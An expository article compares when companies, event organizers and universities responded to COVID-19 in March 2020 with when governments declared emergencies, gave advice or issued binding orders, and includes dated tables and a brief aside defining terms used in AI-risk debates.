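# Private organizations acting ahead of governments in March 2020

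## What governments had said and ordered by mid-March 2020

In the first half of March 2020, sports leagues, companies, universities and much of the public in the United States cut back their contact with other people because of COVID-19, a new respiratory disease. Many did so before any government required it. Because many American universities belong to a state, it is more useful to ask whether a decision came before an official order, meaning a legally binding government instruction, than whether the organization that made it was private.

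The idea that businesses had acted before governments was already circulating at the time. *CEOs fill leadership void during coronavirus crisis*, an Axios column from those weeks, judged that most office closures and league shutdowns had come "well ahead of government directives", but made an exception for two governors, Mike DeWine of Ohio and J.B. Pritzker of Illinois. As that exception suggests, whether an organization acted ahead of the government depends on which government is meant. It also depends on whether that government had by then declared an emergency, given advice or issued an order.

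### Emergency declarations

A government's emergency declaration makes money and powers available, but does not itself require people to stay home. Most of the famous dates of early 2020 are the dates of such declarations.

The earliest formal alert came from the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations. Its chronology of the outbreak (WHO, 2020) starts on 31 December 2019, when health officials in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. A committee of independent experts met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether this was a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal alert under the treaty that governs how countries report outbreaks. A week later the committee agreed that it was, and WHO's Director-General declared the emergency on 30 January. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations*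 (2020) lists 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths in China, but only 83 cases detected elsewhere, in 18 countries. The committee still thought that countries could interrupt the spread. It advised them to prepare to find cases, isolate patients and trace contacts, and it did not recommend any restriction on travel or trade.

WHO's official alarm dates from its emergency declaration in January 2020, almost six weeks before the Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. People remember the later date better, but Almendron's *Coronavirus* (2020), a commentary on the timing, points out that the January emergency was already the highest alert that WHO is obliged to declare. By 11 March, WHO (2020) had counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries and 4,291 deaths. The Director-General said that calling the outbreak a pandemic "doesn't change what countries should do", according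 to *WHO characterizes COVID-19 as a pandemic* (2020) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

The United States followed WHO's first declaration within a day. On 31 January the health secretary, Azar (2020), determined that a public health emergency existed nationwide and had existed since 27 January. The effect was narrow. According to HSToday's *HHS Declares Public Health Emergency for United States for 2019 Novel Coronavirus* (2020), state and local health departments could more easily ask to reassign staff whose salaries came from certain federal programs. In the same announcement, Azar told the public that the risk to Americans "remains low".

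Local and state governments then declared emergencies of their own. Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, declared a local health emergency on 10 February, and San Francisco declared an emergency on 25 February. Washington State followed on 29 February, the day health officials in Seattle announced what they believed was the country's first death from the disease. Governor Jay Inslee directed state agencies to use all necessary resources and made the National Guard available, according to the Washington Governor's Office's *Inslee issues COVID-19 emergency proclamation*. He gave the public only health professionals' advice to wash hands, clean surfaces and stay home when sick. Ballotpedia's chronology dates his stay-at-home order to 23 March, more than three weeks later.

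President Trump's national emergency proclamation of 13 March let the health secretary waive rules of Medicare, Medicaid and other health programs (Federal Register, 2020). It did not require businesses to close or people to stay home. The only restrictions on movement it mentions are quarantines for Americans evacuated from abroad and bans on entry by foreign travelers who had recently been in China, Iran or much of Europe. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19* notes that Trump made a second declaration that day, under a separate law, which opened federal disaster aid to every state. The White House put that aid at more than $42 billion.

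Emergency declarations tended to come first and stay-at-home orders last. Lasry, Kidder and colleagues (2020), in *Timing of Community Mitigation and Changes in Reported COVID-19 and Community Mobility*, traced the sequence of policies in Seattle, San Francisco, New York City and New Orleans. In all four areas, an emergency declaration came first and had no sustained effect on how much people moved about. The stay-at-home order came last everywhere except New Orleans, where three parishes later added a curfew.

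### Advice and orders

Advice and orders are harder to separate because officials often issued them together. The San Francisco Department of Public Health's *Order of the Health Officer C19-02* (2020), issued on 7 March, applied only to city-owned buildings but came with recommendations for everyone else. For example, it advised people aged 60 and over to avoid gatherings of about 50 or more unless attendance was essential. The department's *Order of the Health Officer C19-05* (2020) prohibited indoor gatherings of 1,000 people or more from 1 p.m. on 11 March. In the same paragraph, the health officer "strongly recommends" canceling events of more than 250, so the order discouraged an indoor event for 900 people but did not ban it.

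The federal government gave only advice. On 16 March the White House asked all Americans, for 15 days, to avoid groups of more than ten, discretionary travel, and eating or drinking in bars and restaurants. In that day's briefing, transcribed in the White House's *Remarks by President Trump, Vice President Pence*, Trump calls these measures "strong suggestions" and says that he is not considering a nationwide lockdown and that people are already "self-containing" to a large extent. The first item in the White House's published guidelines, *15 Days to Slow the Spread*, is to follow the directions of state and local authorities. Those authorities made the binding decisions, and the federal government never ordered Americans to stay home.

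Ohio's government acted ahead of a private organizer when it issued its first order on 5 March, before the state had any confirmed cases (WCPO, *Health director orders limited spectators at Arnold festival*). The order concerned the Arnold Sports Festival, a fitness and bodybuilding show worth more than $50 million to the city of Columbus. On 3 March, officials announced that most of the festival would go ahead without spectators (Associated Press, 2020). Two days later, DeWine said it had become clear that this "could only be accomplished through an order" (WVXU, *Ohio Issues Public Order Banning Most Spectators*), and the state's health director, Amy Acton, issued one.

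Santa Clara County was the next to act on a large scale. On 9 March its health officer, Sara Cody, announced a three-week ban on mass gatherings, starting on 11 March. Santa Clara County's *County of Santa Clara Issues Order to Cancel Mass Gatherings* (2020) describes the ban as mandatory. The threshold was 1,000 people, and the sheriff and the police could enforce the ban, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Santa Clara Co. bans all mass gatherings through end of month*. The county had 43 confirmed cases, 21 of them with no link to travel. On 13 March it lowered the limit to 100 people and allowed gatherings of 35 to 100 only under conditions, according to the *Order imposing a mandatory countywide moratorium on gatherings* (2020). San Francisco also lowered its limit that day. The San Francisco Mayor's Office's *San Francisco Issues Moratorium on Gatherings of 100 or More* (2020) covers all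 non-essential events of 100 or more people.

On 16 March, the health officers of seven Bay Area jurisdictions issued a stay-at-home order, also called "shelter in place", which required residents to remain at home except for listed purposes. They based the decision on a count of 258 confirmed cases and 4 deaths, according to San Mateo County's *Seven Bay Area Jurisdictions Order Residents to Stay Home* (2020). In San Francisco the order took effect at midnight on 17 March, with an exception for essential needs, according to the San Francisco Human Services Agency's *New Public Health Order Requiring Residents Stay at Home* (2020). Within a week, Santa Clara County had gone from banning crowds of 1,000 to ordering nearly everyone to stay home.

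California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March. Yang, Gaulin and colleagues (2025) report in *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* that nearly all other states followed within two to three weeks. They class Utah's measure as voluntary and note that Arkansas never issued a statewide order.

Italy had closed off several towns in late February. It locked down much of the north, home to about a quarter of its population, on 8 March and the whole country on 10 March. The British government advised people on 16 March to avoid non-essential contact, announced a lockdown on 23 March, and gave it legal force on 26 March.

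| Date (2020) | Government or body | Act | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | WHO | Public health emergency of international concern | Declaration, with advice to states |
| 31 January | US health secretary | Public health emergency | Declaration |
| 29 February | Washington State | State of emergency | Declaration |
| 5 March | Ohio | Most spectators barred from one festival | Order |
| 8–10 March | Italy | Lockdown of much of the north, then of the country | Order |
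| 9 March | Santa Clara County | No gatherings of 1,000 or more, from 11 March | Order |
| 11 March | WHO | Outbreak called a pandemic | Description, with no new powers |
| 11 March | San Francisco | No gatherings of 1,000 or more; cancel those above 250 | Order for the first, advice for the second |
| 12 March | Ohio | No gatherings of 100 or more; schools closed from 16 March | Order |
| 13 March | Santa Clara County, San Francisco | Limit lowered to about 100 people | Order |
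| 13 March | US president | National emergency | Declaration |
| 16 March | White House | 15-day guidelines | Advice |
| 16 March | Seven Bay Area jurisdictions | Stay home, from 17 March | Order |
| 16 March | Britain | Avoid non-essential contact | Advice |
| 19 March | California | Stay home | Order |
| 22 March | Ohio | Stay home | Order |
| 23 March | Washington State | Stay home | Order |
| 23 March | Britain | Lockdown, in law from 26 March | Order |

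### Ahead of what?

A private body can be ahead of an official order, official advice or public information, and it may be ahead of one but behind another. Suppose an association canceled a 400-person conference in San Francisco on the morning of 12 March. It would have been a day ahead of the order, because the city banned events of that size on 13 March, but a day behind the advice, because the health officer had asked organizers on 11 March to cancel anything above 250 people. It would have been far behind the public information, because WHO had declared an emergency six weeks earlier and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had warned Americans on 25 February that the disruption to everyday life might be severe. If the conference had been for 1,200 people, the association would have been behind the order as well.

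A private decision's lead time is how long it came before the matching official order, which was one day in this example. This lead does not necessarily show foresight, because the association may just have been doing what the health officer asked.

Differences in date and place can distort the measurement. Santa Clara County announced its first ban two days before it took effect, and Ohio announced its school closures four days ahead. A private announcement should therefore be compared with the government's announcement, and a private closure with the day the order took effect. When the NBA, the American professional basketball league, suspended its season on the evening of 11 March, San Francisco had banned large crowds some hours earlier, while other cities with teams had no such ban.

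### Governments that moved early

Ohio kept its early lead among the states. On 12 March DeWine announced that schools would close for three weeks, which he called an extended spring break (WOUB, *Gov. DeWine Announces Three-Week Spring Break Extension for K-12 Schools*, 2020). The same day Acton signed a ban on gatherings of 100 or more, including parades, fairs and festivals (Ohio Governor's Office, *Ohio Bans Mass Gatherings of 100 or More*, 2020). The order still left a great deal to private judgment. It exempted shopping malls and places of worship, among others, and DeWine said that organizations would have to decide for themselves whether staying open was worth the risk (Ingles, 2020). Five days later the Associated Press ran a story headlined *Ohio governor's early actions on virus now winning praise* (2020). DeWine was later with his stay-at-home order, which came on 22 March (National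 Governors Association, *Ohio*), three days after California's.

Several Asian governments had acted much sooner. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day Wuhan first reported cases. Singapore announced on 31 January that it would turn away visitors who had recently been in mainland China. WHO's committee had declined to recommend travel restrictions the day before, so Singapore was acting ahead of official advice and against it. South Korea raised its outbreak alert to the highest level on 23 February and relied on mass testing and contact tracing. It never imposed a nationwide stay-at-home order, so there is no order date against which to measure how early a Korean firm sent its staff home.

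People debating artificial intelligence have since cited March 2020 as evidence, because private organizations and governments both had to decide how to respond to a growing danger before its full extent was clear. In that debate, an AI warning is an incident or test result suggesting that AI systems could cause serious harm if development continues unchanged. A gradual takeoff is AI progress in which abilities rise over years, leaving time to see such warnings and respond.

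## Companies: cancelled events, closed shops and remote work

Most companies in Europe and the United States had no official order to follow when they first had to decide what to do about COVID-19. The earliest large example came in mid-February 2020, when nearly all confirmed infections were still in China.

### Mobile World Congress

Mobile World Congress, the main trade fair of the mobile phone industry, brings about 100,000 visitors to Barcelona each year. The GSMA, an association of mobile network operators, organizes the fair and had scheduled the 2020 event for 24 to 27 February. On 29 January the GSMA (2020) announced that the fair would "proceed as planned" and promised to follow the recommendations of WHO and the Chinese and Spanish health authorities. In a later statement the GSMA (2020) reported "minimal impact" so far and listed precautions such as extra cleaning.

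Spain had confirmed only two coronavirus cases by 12 February, neither on the mainland, and its health minister, Salvador Illa, said publicly that the state of public health did not require cancelling the Mobile World Congress. Sony, Amazon and Ericsson withdrew early anyway, and AT&T and Sprint joined them, according to Next TV's *Mobile World Congress Canceled Over Coronavirus Concerns* (2020). Binnie, Rosemain and Busvine (2020) reported that Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone, BT and Nokia then pulled out too. Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone are mobile operators, which the GSMA represents, so by then the association's own members were withdrawing from the event.

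According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC Barcelona 2020 cancelled* (2020), the council of the GSMA, which organizes the fair, held an emergency meeting on 12 February, and early reports were that the fair would go ahead. The GSMA canceled it later that day. In *GSMA Statement on MWC Barcelona 2020 from John Hoffman, CEO GSMA Limited*, its chief executive, Hoffman (2020), blamed "global concern regarding the coronavirus outbreak, travel concern and other circumstances", and in the same sentence referred to Barcelona's "safe and healthy environment".

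Private companies brought about the cancellation of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. Spain did not lock down until 14 March, more than two weeks after the fair was due to close, so no government order would have stopped it. The organizer, the GSMA, largely followed its exhibitors. Each exhibitor had only to decide whether to send its own staff, which was fairly easy and did not require a view on whether the fair would spread the disease in Spain. Once enough of them had withdrawn, the GSMA had little left to run. Much of the cost fell on people who had no say in the decision, as organizers had expected the fair to bring Barcelona about €490 million and 14,000 temporary jobs.

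### Remote work in San Francisco and Seattle

Twitter has one of the clearest claims to have been the first large technology company to act. On 2 March it announced that it was "strongly encouraging" all employees worldwide to work from home if they could (Twitter, 2020). Square, a payments company with the same chief executive, Jack Dorsey, did the same that day. Twitter had about 5,000 staff and Square about 4,000, and both companies had also suspended non-critical travel and events (Abril, 2020). On 11 March Twitter made remote work mandatory for nearly all employees (Axios, *Twitter mandates all employees work from home*, 2020).

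San Francisco, where both companies had their headquarters, announced its stay-at-home order on 16 March. Twitter's first step came two weeks before the order, and its mandatory rule came five days before it. Before Twitter acted, Nancy Messonnier, who led the CDC's work on respiratory diseases, had publicly mentioned more telework as something businesses could do if the disease spread locally, at the agency's briefing on 25 February.

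It is harder to tell whether the Seattle companies acted before the county, because their decisions and the county's advice came on the same day, Wednesday 4 March. The county's announcement, Public Health – Seattle & King County's *State and local officials announce new recommendations to reduce risk of spread* (2020), is timed at 1:00 p.m. King County then had 31 confirmed cases, including nine deaths. The department's *New Public Health Recommendations to Slow the Spread of Coronavirus* (2020) advised employers to "maximize telecommuting options for as many employees as possible", and the department said it was "recommending, but not requiring" this.

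On 4 March, Microsoft told all staff who could work from home to do so through 25 March, saying it was adjusting its guidance "in response to these new recommendations". Amazon emailed a new policy to its Seattle staff late that evening. GeekWire, which obtained the email, attributed the policy to guidance that county officials had issued earlier in the day. GeekWire also reported that Boeing put more emphasis on remote work the next night in response to health officials. All three companies followed official advice without waiting for an order, and Washington's stay-at-home order came 19 days after Microsoft's memo.

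The few hours between the county's announcement and the companies' emails are weak evidence of who influenced whom, because the companies knew what was coming. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told The New York Times that the company had advance notice of the county's recommendations. The Times account, which the NZ Herald carried, also describes a call that Microsoft's senior leaders held on 29 February, hours after officials announced the death near Seattle. Smith worried that smart people without expertise would decide badly. One person on the call, Colleen Daly, turned out to have a doctorate in public health, and she phoned contacts at the county health department. The leaders then agreed to follow public health guidance rather than act ahead of it. Outside the Seattle area and the San Francisco Bay Area, Microsoft likewise asked people to work from home only where health officials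 recommended it.

Seattle's employers and county officials shared information and plans from the start, so it makes little sense to look for a single leader. Private institutions arguably saw the danger before the government acted on it, though. *Saving a city* (Fry, 2020) describes a dinner on 25 February of Challenge Seattle, a group of 19 large local employers and institutions. Susan Mullaney, who ran a regional health care organization, told the others how bad she expected the outbreak to be. Christine Gregoire, a former governor who headed the group, went through projections by Trevor Bedford, an epidemiologist at a Seattle cancer research center. After the first death, Gregoire began daily calls for employers, and county officials took part. The companies agreed to act alike where they could, and officials gave them notice of new policies.

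Some local decisions came before the county's advice. Amazon had stopped nonessential travel within the United States before officials announced any American death. F5 Networks, a Seattle technology company, closed its office tower for cleaning over the weekend of 29 February, after an employee had been in close contact with a confirmed case. It also called off an investor meeting in New York, and Fry reports that its share price fell sharply. The employee then tested negative. The chief executive told Fry that for a couple of days "it looked like a bad decision". King County also acted slightly ahead of its own public advice. Its *Operational changes as we respond to novel coronavirus* (2020), dated 3 March, directed county employees to telecommuting agreements.

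Microsoft's rule was to follow local guidance, but its memo of 4 March also applied King County's advice to its Bay Area offices. Facebook acted there a day later, citing "guidance from Santa Clara County today", according to Fortune (2020).

On 10 March, Google recommended that all its staff in North America, more than 100,000 people, stay home until at least 10 April, according to Los Angeles Times' *Google tells more than 100,000 employees in North America to work from* (2020). The next day it extended the request to Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Other technology companies' recommendations had mostly been narrower, according to Axios' *Google asks all North American employees to work from home* (2020). Google's headquarters are in Santa Clara County, where the guidance that Facebook had cited was already five days old. But most of Google's other American offices were in places where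 no authority had yet advised remote work, and the White House did not do so nationally until 16 March. Amazon made its own recommendation global on 12 March.

These decisions caused little disruption for the companies that made them. Microsoft's main campus went from more than 40,000 people a day to fewer than 5,000. Executives tracked how often engineers submitted code changes, and the pace recovered after a small dip on the first day. But the hourly workers who cooked, cleaned and drove shuttles for the absent staff risked losing income. Microsoft had about 4,500 of these workers, most of them employed by other firms. In Microsoft's *As we work to protect public health*, posted on 5 March, Smith promised that they would keep their regular pay. Axios' *Tech giants promise to pay hourly workers while employees telecommute* (2020) reported that other large technology companies made similar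 promises.

### Who could work from home at all

Amazon's global recommendation to work from home left out most of its warehouse workers and delivery drivers because they could not do their jobs remotely (Fortune, 2020). Most American workers could not do theirs remotely either.

The best-known estimate comes from the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* They used O*NET, a federal database that describes nearly a thousand occupations, largely from surveys of workers. They classed an occupation as impossible to do from home if its typical survey answers met any one of a list of conditions, such as working outdoors every day, spending most of the time walking, or using email less than once a month. They then combined this classification with federal counts of workers in each occupation.

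This method classified 37% of American jobs as possible to do entirely from home, and those jobs paid 46% of all wages. These figures imply that jobs that could be done from home paid on average about 45% more than jobs that could not. Most jobs in finance and professional services could be done from home, but very few in retail, farming, hotels or restaurants could. The share was above 45% in San Francisco and San Jose and at most 30% in Las Vegas. The estimate ignores how well the work would go, so it counts most education jobs as possible from home regardless of the quality of remote teaching.

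Surveys that spring found remote work on roughly the scale that Dingel and Neiman thought possible. Erik Brynjolfsson, John Horton, Adam Ozimek and colleagues surveyed Americans online in early April and early May for *COVID-19 and Remote Work* (2020). Of those who had held a job before the pandemic, 35% had switched from commuting to working from home. Including people who already worked from home brought the total to about half, more than Dingel and Neiman's method allows. The survey may have reached too many people with desk jobs, and some respondents who worked only partly from home may have been included. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and Karel Mertens, in *Work from Home After the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2020), counted only people who worked entirely from home, and found that their share of workers rose from 8% in February to 35% in May.

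Most states had issued stay-at-home orders by then, so neither survey shows how many people would have switched to remote work without one. Both do show how unequal access to remote work was. A technology company could send nearly all its staff home and keep operating, but a restaurant or factory that did the same generally had to stop.

### Apple's shops

Apple's decision to close its shops is therefore a better test of whether companies were willing to lose money. Early on Saturday 14 March, Apple announced that it would close all its shops outside Greater China until 27 March. Fortune (2020) reported that there were nearly 460 of these shops, about 270 of them in the United States, and that Apple promised hourly staff their normal pay.

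Apple had already closed its shops in China at the start of February and had reopened the last of them the day before the announcement, according to Engadget's *All Apple Stores outside of Greater China are closing until March 27th* (2020). Its shops in Italy and Spain were also shut by then. The chief executive, Tim Cook, presented the closures as a lesson from China, where the company had learned that reducing density and keeping people apart was the best way to limit transmission. Apple had weeks of experience with closures that a retailer with shops only in the United States did not have.

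Apple closed its US shops before any comparable government order. The Bay Area's stay-at-home order, which shut most shops around Apple's headquarters, followed two days later, and California's five days later. Most of the 270 shops were in states that acted after California, so they closed even further ahead of government orders. In parts of Europe the closures came hardly any earlier than the orders. France, for instance, ordered shops selling non-essential goods to close from midnight that Saturday.

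Apple lost sales by closing its shops, but it could afford to. Its online store stayed open, and its shops, website and direct sales force together made only about 31% of its sales in its 2019 financial year. The rest went through phone carriers and other sellers. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, also closed its shops and promised to pay staff for their scheduled hours, Axios reported. It too sold online, and its bikes were a substitute for going to the gym. Closing would have been a much greater financial risk for a small shop with no website and a month's cash in the bank.

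### South by Southwest and its insurance

South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas, was scheduled for 13 to 22 March 2020. Like Mobile World Congress, it was losing participants. Netflix, TikTok, Intel and the news site Mashable had withdrawn, and more than 50,000 people had signed a petition to cancel the festival, according to Fortune (2020). Unlike the organizers of Mobile World Congress, the SXSW organizers did not cancel in response.

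On 6 March Austin's mayor, Steve Adler, declared a local disaster and issued an order that stopped the SXSW festival. The organizers' announcement, quoted in O'Dea's *SXSW 2020 cancelled by City of Austin due to coronavirus* (2020), attributes the cancellation to the city. The Texas Music Office, a state agency that had planned an event there, also gave the city and county declarations as the cause in *TMO Events at SXSW 2020 Have Been Cancelled* (2020). The organizers had some official support for not cancelling sooner. They pointed out that as late as 4 March, Austin's health department had seen "no evidence" that closing the festival would make the community safer.

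Roland Swenson, a co-founder and the chief executive of SXSW, said that the festival's insurance covered terrorism, injury, property destruction and weather, but not communicable diseases. Insurance Journal's *SXSW Said Not to Be Insured for Cancellation of 2020 Event* (2020) reported the gap two days after the cancellation, and a spokesman confirmed it the following week, according to The Jakarta Post (2020). Another co-founder, Nick Barbaro, told his newspaper, the Austin Chronicle, that the city's part in the decision did not affect the coverage, in remarks that Music Business Worldwide repeated. Many people at the time suspected that the organizers were waiting for the city to cancel because their insurance would pay only if a government stopped the event, but the founders' account contradicts this, as Hypebot noted.

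So the organizers would not have gained an insurance payout by waiting. Being uninsured may instead have given them a reason to wait, since they would bear the loss whoever canceled, and waiting left some chance of avoiding it. They may also have wanted the city to order the cancellation because many contracts excuse a party that the law prevents from performing, though this is a guess about their motives. Insurers were unlikely to sell other organizers coverage for coronavirus cancellations later in the year, according to The Texas Tribune (2020), whose own festival had no insurance for disease.

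Within days of the cancellation, SXSW laid off about a third of its year-round staff. It offered ticket holders entry to a later festival instead of a refund, and some of them sued. Austin lost its largest annual event, which had brought the city an estimated $356 million the year before.

### Companies that stayed open

Even in Seattle, some companies that joined Challenge Seattle's calls kept people at work. Costco told headquarters staff to keep coming to the office, and dropped the requirement in mid-March after an employee had died of COVID-19. Starbucks had closed 80% of its shops in China during the outbreak there, but when an employee at a downtown Seattle shop fell ill on 6 March, the company cleaned the shop and reopened it a few days later. A barista in Philadelphia started a petition to close the cafés, and it had 37,400 signatures by the time Starbucks moved mainly to drive-through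 service. Boeing kept its aircraft factories running until late March and stopped after a quality inspector died. Fry, who reports all three cases, notes that the state classed Boeing as essential, so no order would have closed it.

Tesla kept its car factory in Fremont, California, open despite a county order. The factory employed about 10,000 people and was in Alameda County, one of the seven Bay Area jurisdictions that ordered residents to stay home from 17 March. That day the county sheriff's office announced that Tesla was not an essential business and could keep only minimum basic operations. Tesla went on making cars, and on 19 March it agreed to stop at the end of 23 March, six days after the order took effect. In May its chief executive, Elon Musk, restarted production while the county was still negotiating the date. He wrote on Twitter that if anyone was arrested, it should be him.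 He told workers they could stay home without pay if they felt uneasy.

Meatpacking plants had a stronger claim to stay open because they supplied food, but staying open led to serious outbreaks among their workers. The Smithfield pork plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, had its first cases in March. The company offered employees a $500 bonus for not missing shifts. It announced an indefinite closure on 12 April, a day after the governor and the mayor had asked it to suspend work. Jonathan Steinberg, Erin Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Outbreak Among Employees at a Meat Processing Facility*, counted 929 infected employees by 25 April, about a quarter of the workforce, and two deaths. On 28 April President Trump signed an executive order intended to keep meat plants open. Because the federal government was discouraging closures in this industry, the usual comparison of private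 and official dates does not apply.

The cruise lines had the earliest and clearest warning. In February more than 700 of the 3,711 people aboard the Diamond Princess, a ship under quarantine in Japan, caught the disease. Other cruise ships kept sailing. On 8 March the US State Department advised Americans, especially those with health conditions, not to travel by cruise ship. Viking suspended its voyages on 11 March and Princess, which operated the Diamond Princess, on 12 March. The other major lines stopped departures from American ports on 13 March, a day before the CDC issued a binding order. Trump announced that four of the largest companies had stopped at his request, so they may not have acted ahead of the government. Passengers and crews were at risk until the voyages stopped, and thousands of crew members were still stuck at sea weeks later.

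### Testing the Axios claim

The Axios column of 16 March 2020 said that most closures came "well ahead of government directives". Four days earlier, an editorial in The Washington Times (2020) had already praised the private sector for closing venues "absent a government order". The dates of the main cases allow a rough check of these claims.

| Decision | Date (2020) | Had officials already advised it? | Matching official order | Lead over the order |
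|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSMA cancels Mobile World Congress | 12 February | No | None before the fair's closing day | No order to compare |
| Twitter encourages remote work | 2 March | Not locally | San Francisco, 16 March | 14 days |
| Microsoft and Amazon send Seattle staff home | 4 March | Yes, hours earlier | Washington State, 23 March | 19 days |
| SXSW's organizers wait for the city | 6 March | No | Austin, 6 March | None |
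| Google recommends remote work across North America | 10 March | Near its headquarters, but not in most places | Santa Clara County, 16 March | 6 days |
| Major cruise lines stop US departures | 13 March | Yes, from 8 March | CDC, 14 March | 1 day |
| Apple closes its shops | 14 March | Not in the United States | Bay Area, 16 March | 2 days |
| Tesla stops production at Fremont | 23 March | Yes | Alameda County, from 17 March | 6 days late |

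The claim holds for the technology companies and for Apple if "directives" means binding orders, though Apple was only two days ahead at home. It is much weaker if official advice also counts. Microsoft and Amazon, which had the longest lead over an order in the table, were doing what the county had asked.

The claim that most companies acted early is harder to defend. Axios named a handful of famous companies, the column conceded that not every company was proactive, and nobody had counted the others. The nearest thing to a broad sample comes from Harvard Business School students, who looked at public information on about 320 large and mid-sized American companies four weeks into the crisis. They found that under a third reported doing anything for the community outside the company, according to Dreier and Nelson in *Why some companies leapt to support the COVID-19 response*. That result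 is about donations and medical supplies, so it doesn't show how many companies closed early, but it does suggest that a few well-publicized examples are a poor guide to what most companies did.

Axios also claimed that each closure gave cover to other companies and, "arguably", courage to state and city politicians. There is good evidence for the part about companies. When Microsoft was deciding whether to keep paying its hourly workers, Smith raised the idea on a call with other employers and concluded from their reaction that moving fast would give those employers "air cover". Microsoft published its promise 90 minutes later, and Amazon and Expedia followed. The withdrawals from Barcelona probably worked similarly, with each well-known company that left making it easier for the next to go.

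The evidence that companies influenced politicians is weaker. The best example is Austin, which went from seeing no reason to stop SXSW to stopping it within two days. This followed a week of corporate withdrawals and came before the city had a confirmed case. But Adler said he was acting on the recommendation of the city's health officials, and the withdrawals may only have made that advice easier to accept. In Seattle, the county provided guidance that companies could cite. Ohio restricted the Arnold festival on 5 March, before Google had sent most of its American staff home and more than a week before Apple closed a shop in the United States.

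## Universities: moving classes online and sending students home

American universities began moving classes online in Seattle, in the same week that Microsoft and Amazon sent their office staff there home. On Friday 6 March 2020 the University of Washington announced that classes would stop meeting in person from the following Monday. Young (2020), in *Universities in Washington State Halt In-Person Classes Over Coronavirus Concerns*, called it the first university in the country to do so. Within two weeks every large American university had announced a move online.

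### The order in which universities moved

The University of Washington's president, Ana Mari Cauce, wrote in an email to staff, published by GeekWire, that she was acting "in consultation with public health officials regarding social distancing". King County had issued its advice on remote work two days earlier, and the state had confirmed 70 cases and 10 deaths. The move online covered only the last two weeks of the winter quarter, and Cauce planned to resume normal classes on 30 March. Dormitories and dining halls stayed open, and sports continued. Seattle University made a similar announcement within hours. The Northshore School District, a local government body north of Seattle, had acted before both universities, announcing on 4 March that it would close its 33 schools for up to 14 days.

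On 5 March, Stanford still expected classes to continue as scheduled, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford tells 7,000 undergrads to leave campus* (2020). The next evening, it canceled in-person classes for the rest of the quarter, less than three hours after announcing its first confirmed case, according to The Stanford Daily's *Winter quarter classes, finals to be conducted remotely due to coronavirus concerns* (2020). In *Letter from Provost Drell with COVID-19 updates* (2020), the provost cited both public health guidance on reducing close contact and a wish "to ease anxiety in our community" before final exams.

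Columbia followed on Sunday 8 March, after someone in its community went into quarantine because of a possible exposure. Princeton and the University of California, Berkeley, announced their plans on 9 March. Berkeley had no confirmed cases, and its chancellor, Carol Christ, said the move was meant to protect the community (Los Angeles Times' *UC Berkeley, UC San Diego suspend classes, will go online* (2020)). By the next day, eight of the University of California's nine undergraduate campuses had similar plans, while Merced, the smallest, was still holding classes as normal (Los Angeles Times' *USC, UCLA and other UC campuses announce transition to online learning* (2020)).

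On 10 March, Harvard said it would move classes online and told undergraduates to move out, which the University of Washington had not done. The Ivy League, Harvard's athletic conference, canceled its basketball tournaments the same day. Harvard's president, Lawrence Bacow, said the aim was to keep people from spending long periods close together in classrooms, dining halls and residences (PBS's *As college students leave campuses over COVID-19, new considerations arise*). MIT gave its undergraduates a week to leave, and Berea College in Kentucky gave its students four days.

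| Date announced (March 2020) | University | Public or private | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | University of Washington | Public | Remote classes to the end of the quarter; dormitories stay open |
| 6 | Stanford | Private | Remote classes to the end of the quarter; undergraduates asked on 10 March to leave |
| 7 | Midland, Nebraska | Private | Online until 15 March; more than 60 students in quarantine |
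| 8 | Columbia | Private | No classes for two days, then remote |
| 9 | Berkeley | Public | Most classes online |
| 9 | Princeton | Private | Online after spring break |
| 10 | Harvard | Private | Online after spring break; undergraduates told to leave |
| 11 | Claremont McKenna, California | Private | Online after an extended break; most students required to leave |
| 12 | Union College, New York | Private | Online after spring break; students urged to leave within days |
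| 17 | Prairie View A&M, Texas | Public | Online; students may stay |

### How many moved, and when

The best count comes from Cevasco, North and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 observations and accompanying dataset of non-pharmaceutical interventions across U.S. universities*. They searched the websites and official statements of 575 four-year universities with at least 5,000 students each, about seven million in all. Two team members checked each university separately. Every university announced a move to online teaching between 4 and 20 March, and 73% did so from 11 to 13 March. The earliest date in the data is two days before the announcement that journalists reported as the first, so individual dates may not be exact.

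Moving classes online and emptying dormitories were separate decisions. On average, universities announced online classes on 11 March, discouraged students from living on campus on 14 March, and closed the campus to all but essential staff on 19 March. Only 17% of the universities that discouraged campus housing did so before their state declared an emergency.

States began announcing statewide school closures on 12 March, Ohio among the first, and nearly all had closed their schools by about 25 March. The average university announced its move a day before the first of these closures and well before most of them, but this is a loose comparison because most school closures did not apply to universities. A better comparison is Washington State, where Governor Inslee on 13 March barred colleges from teaching in person, a week after the University of Washington announced its move online.

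### How presidents decided

University presidents could move quickly partly because they generally had the authority to suspend teaching without a vote of the faculty or the governing board. Stanford's provost consulted the chair of the Faculty Senate on the day of the announcement. *4 Colleges, 2 Weeks, One Choice* (Ellis, 2020) follows four presidents through the decision, and their reasons were quite different.

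A phone call from the local health department on 6 March prompted Midland, a university of 1,400 students in Fremont, Nebraska, to act. The state's first case outside quarantine was a woman who had attended a basketball tournament at the local YMCA, where dozens of Midland students had volunteered. The university quarantined the volunteers the next morning and announced online classes that afternoon. Its president, Jody Horner, already knew of the University of Washington's decision, but she was also responding to a specific exposure less than a mile from campus.

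Claremont McKenna had no cases. Its president, Hiram Chodosh, wrote "under/over reaction" in his journal on 6 March and thought there was still time. Two days later, after a wave of closures elsewhere, he felt a decision was imminent but could not cite any new science to justify one. He read an epidemiologist's slides, called the chair of his board, and worried about whether students would be safer on campus or at home. On 11 March the college required most students to leave.

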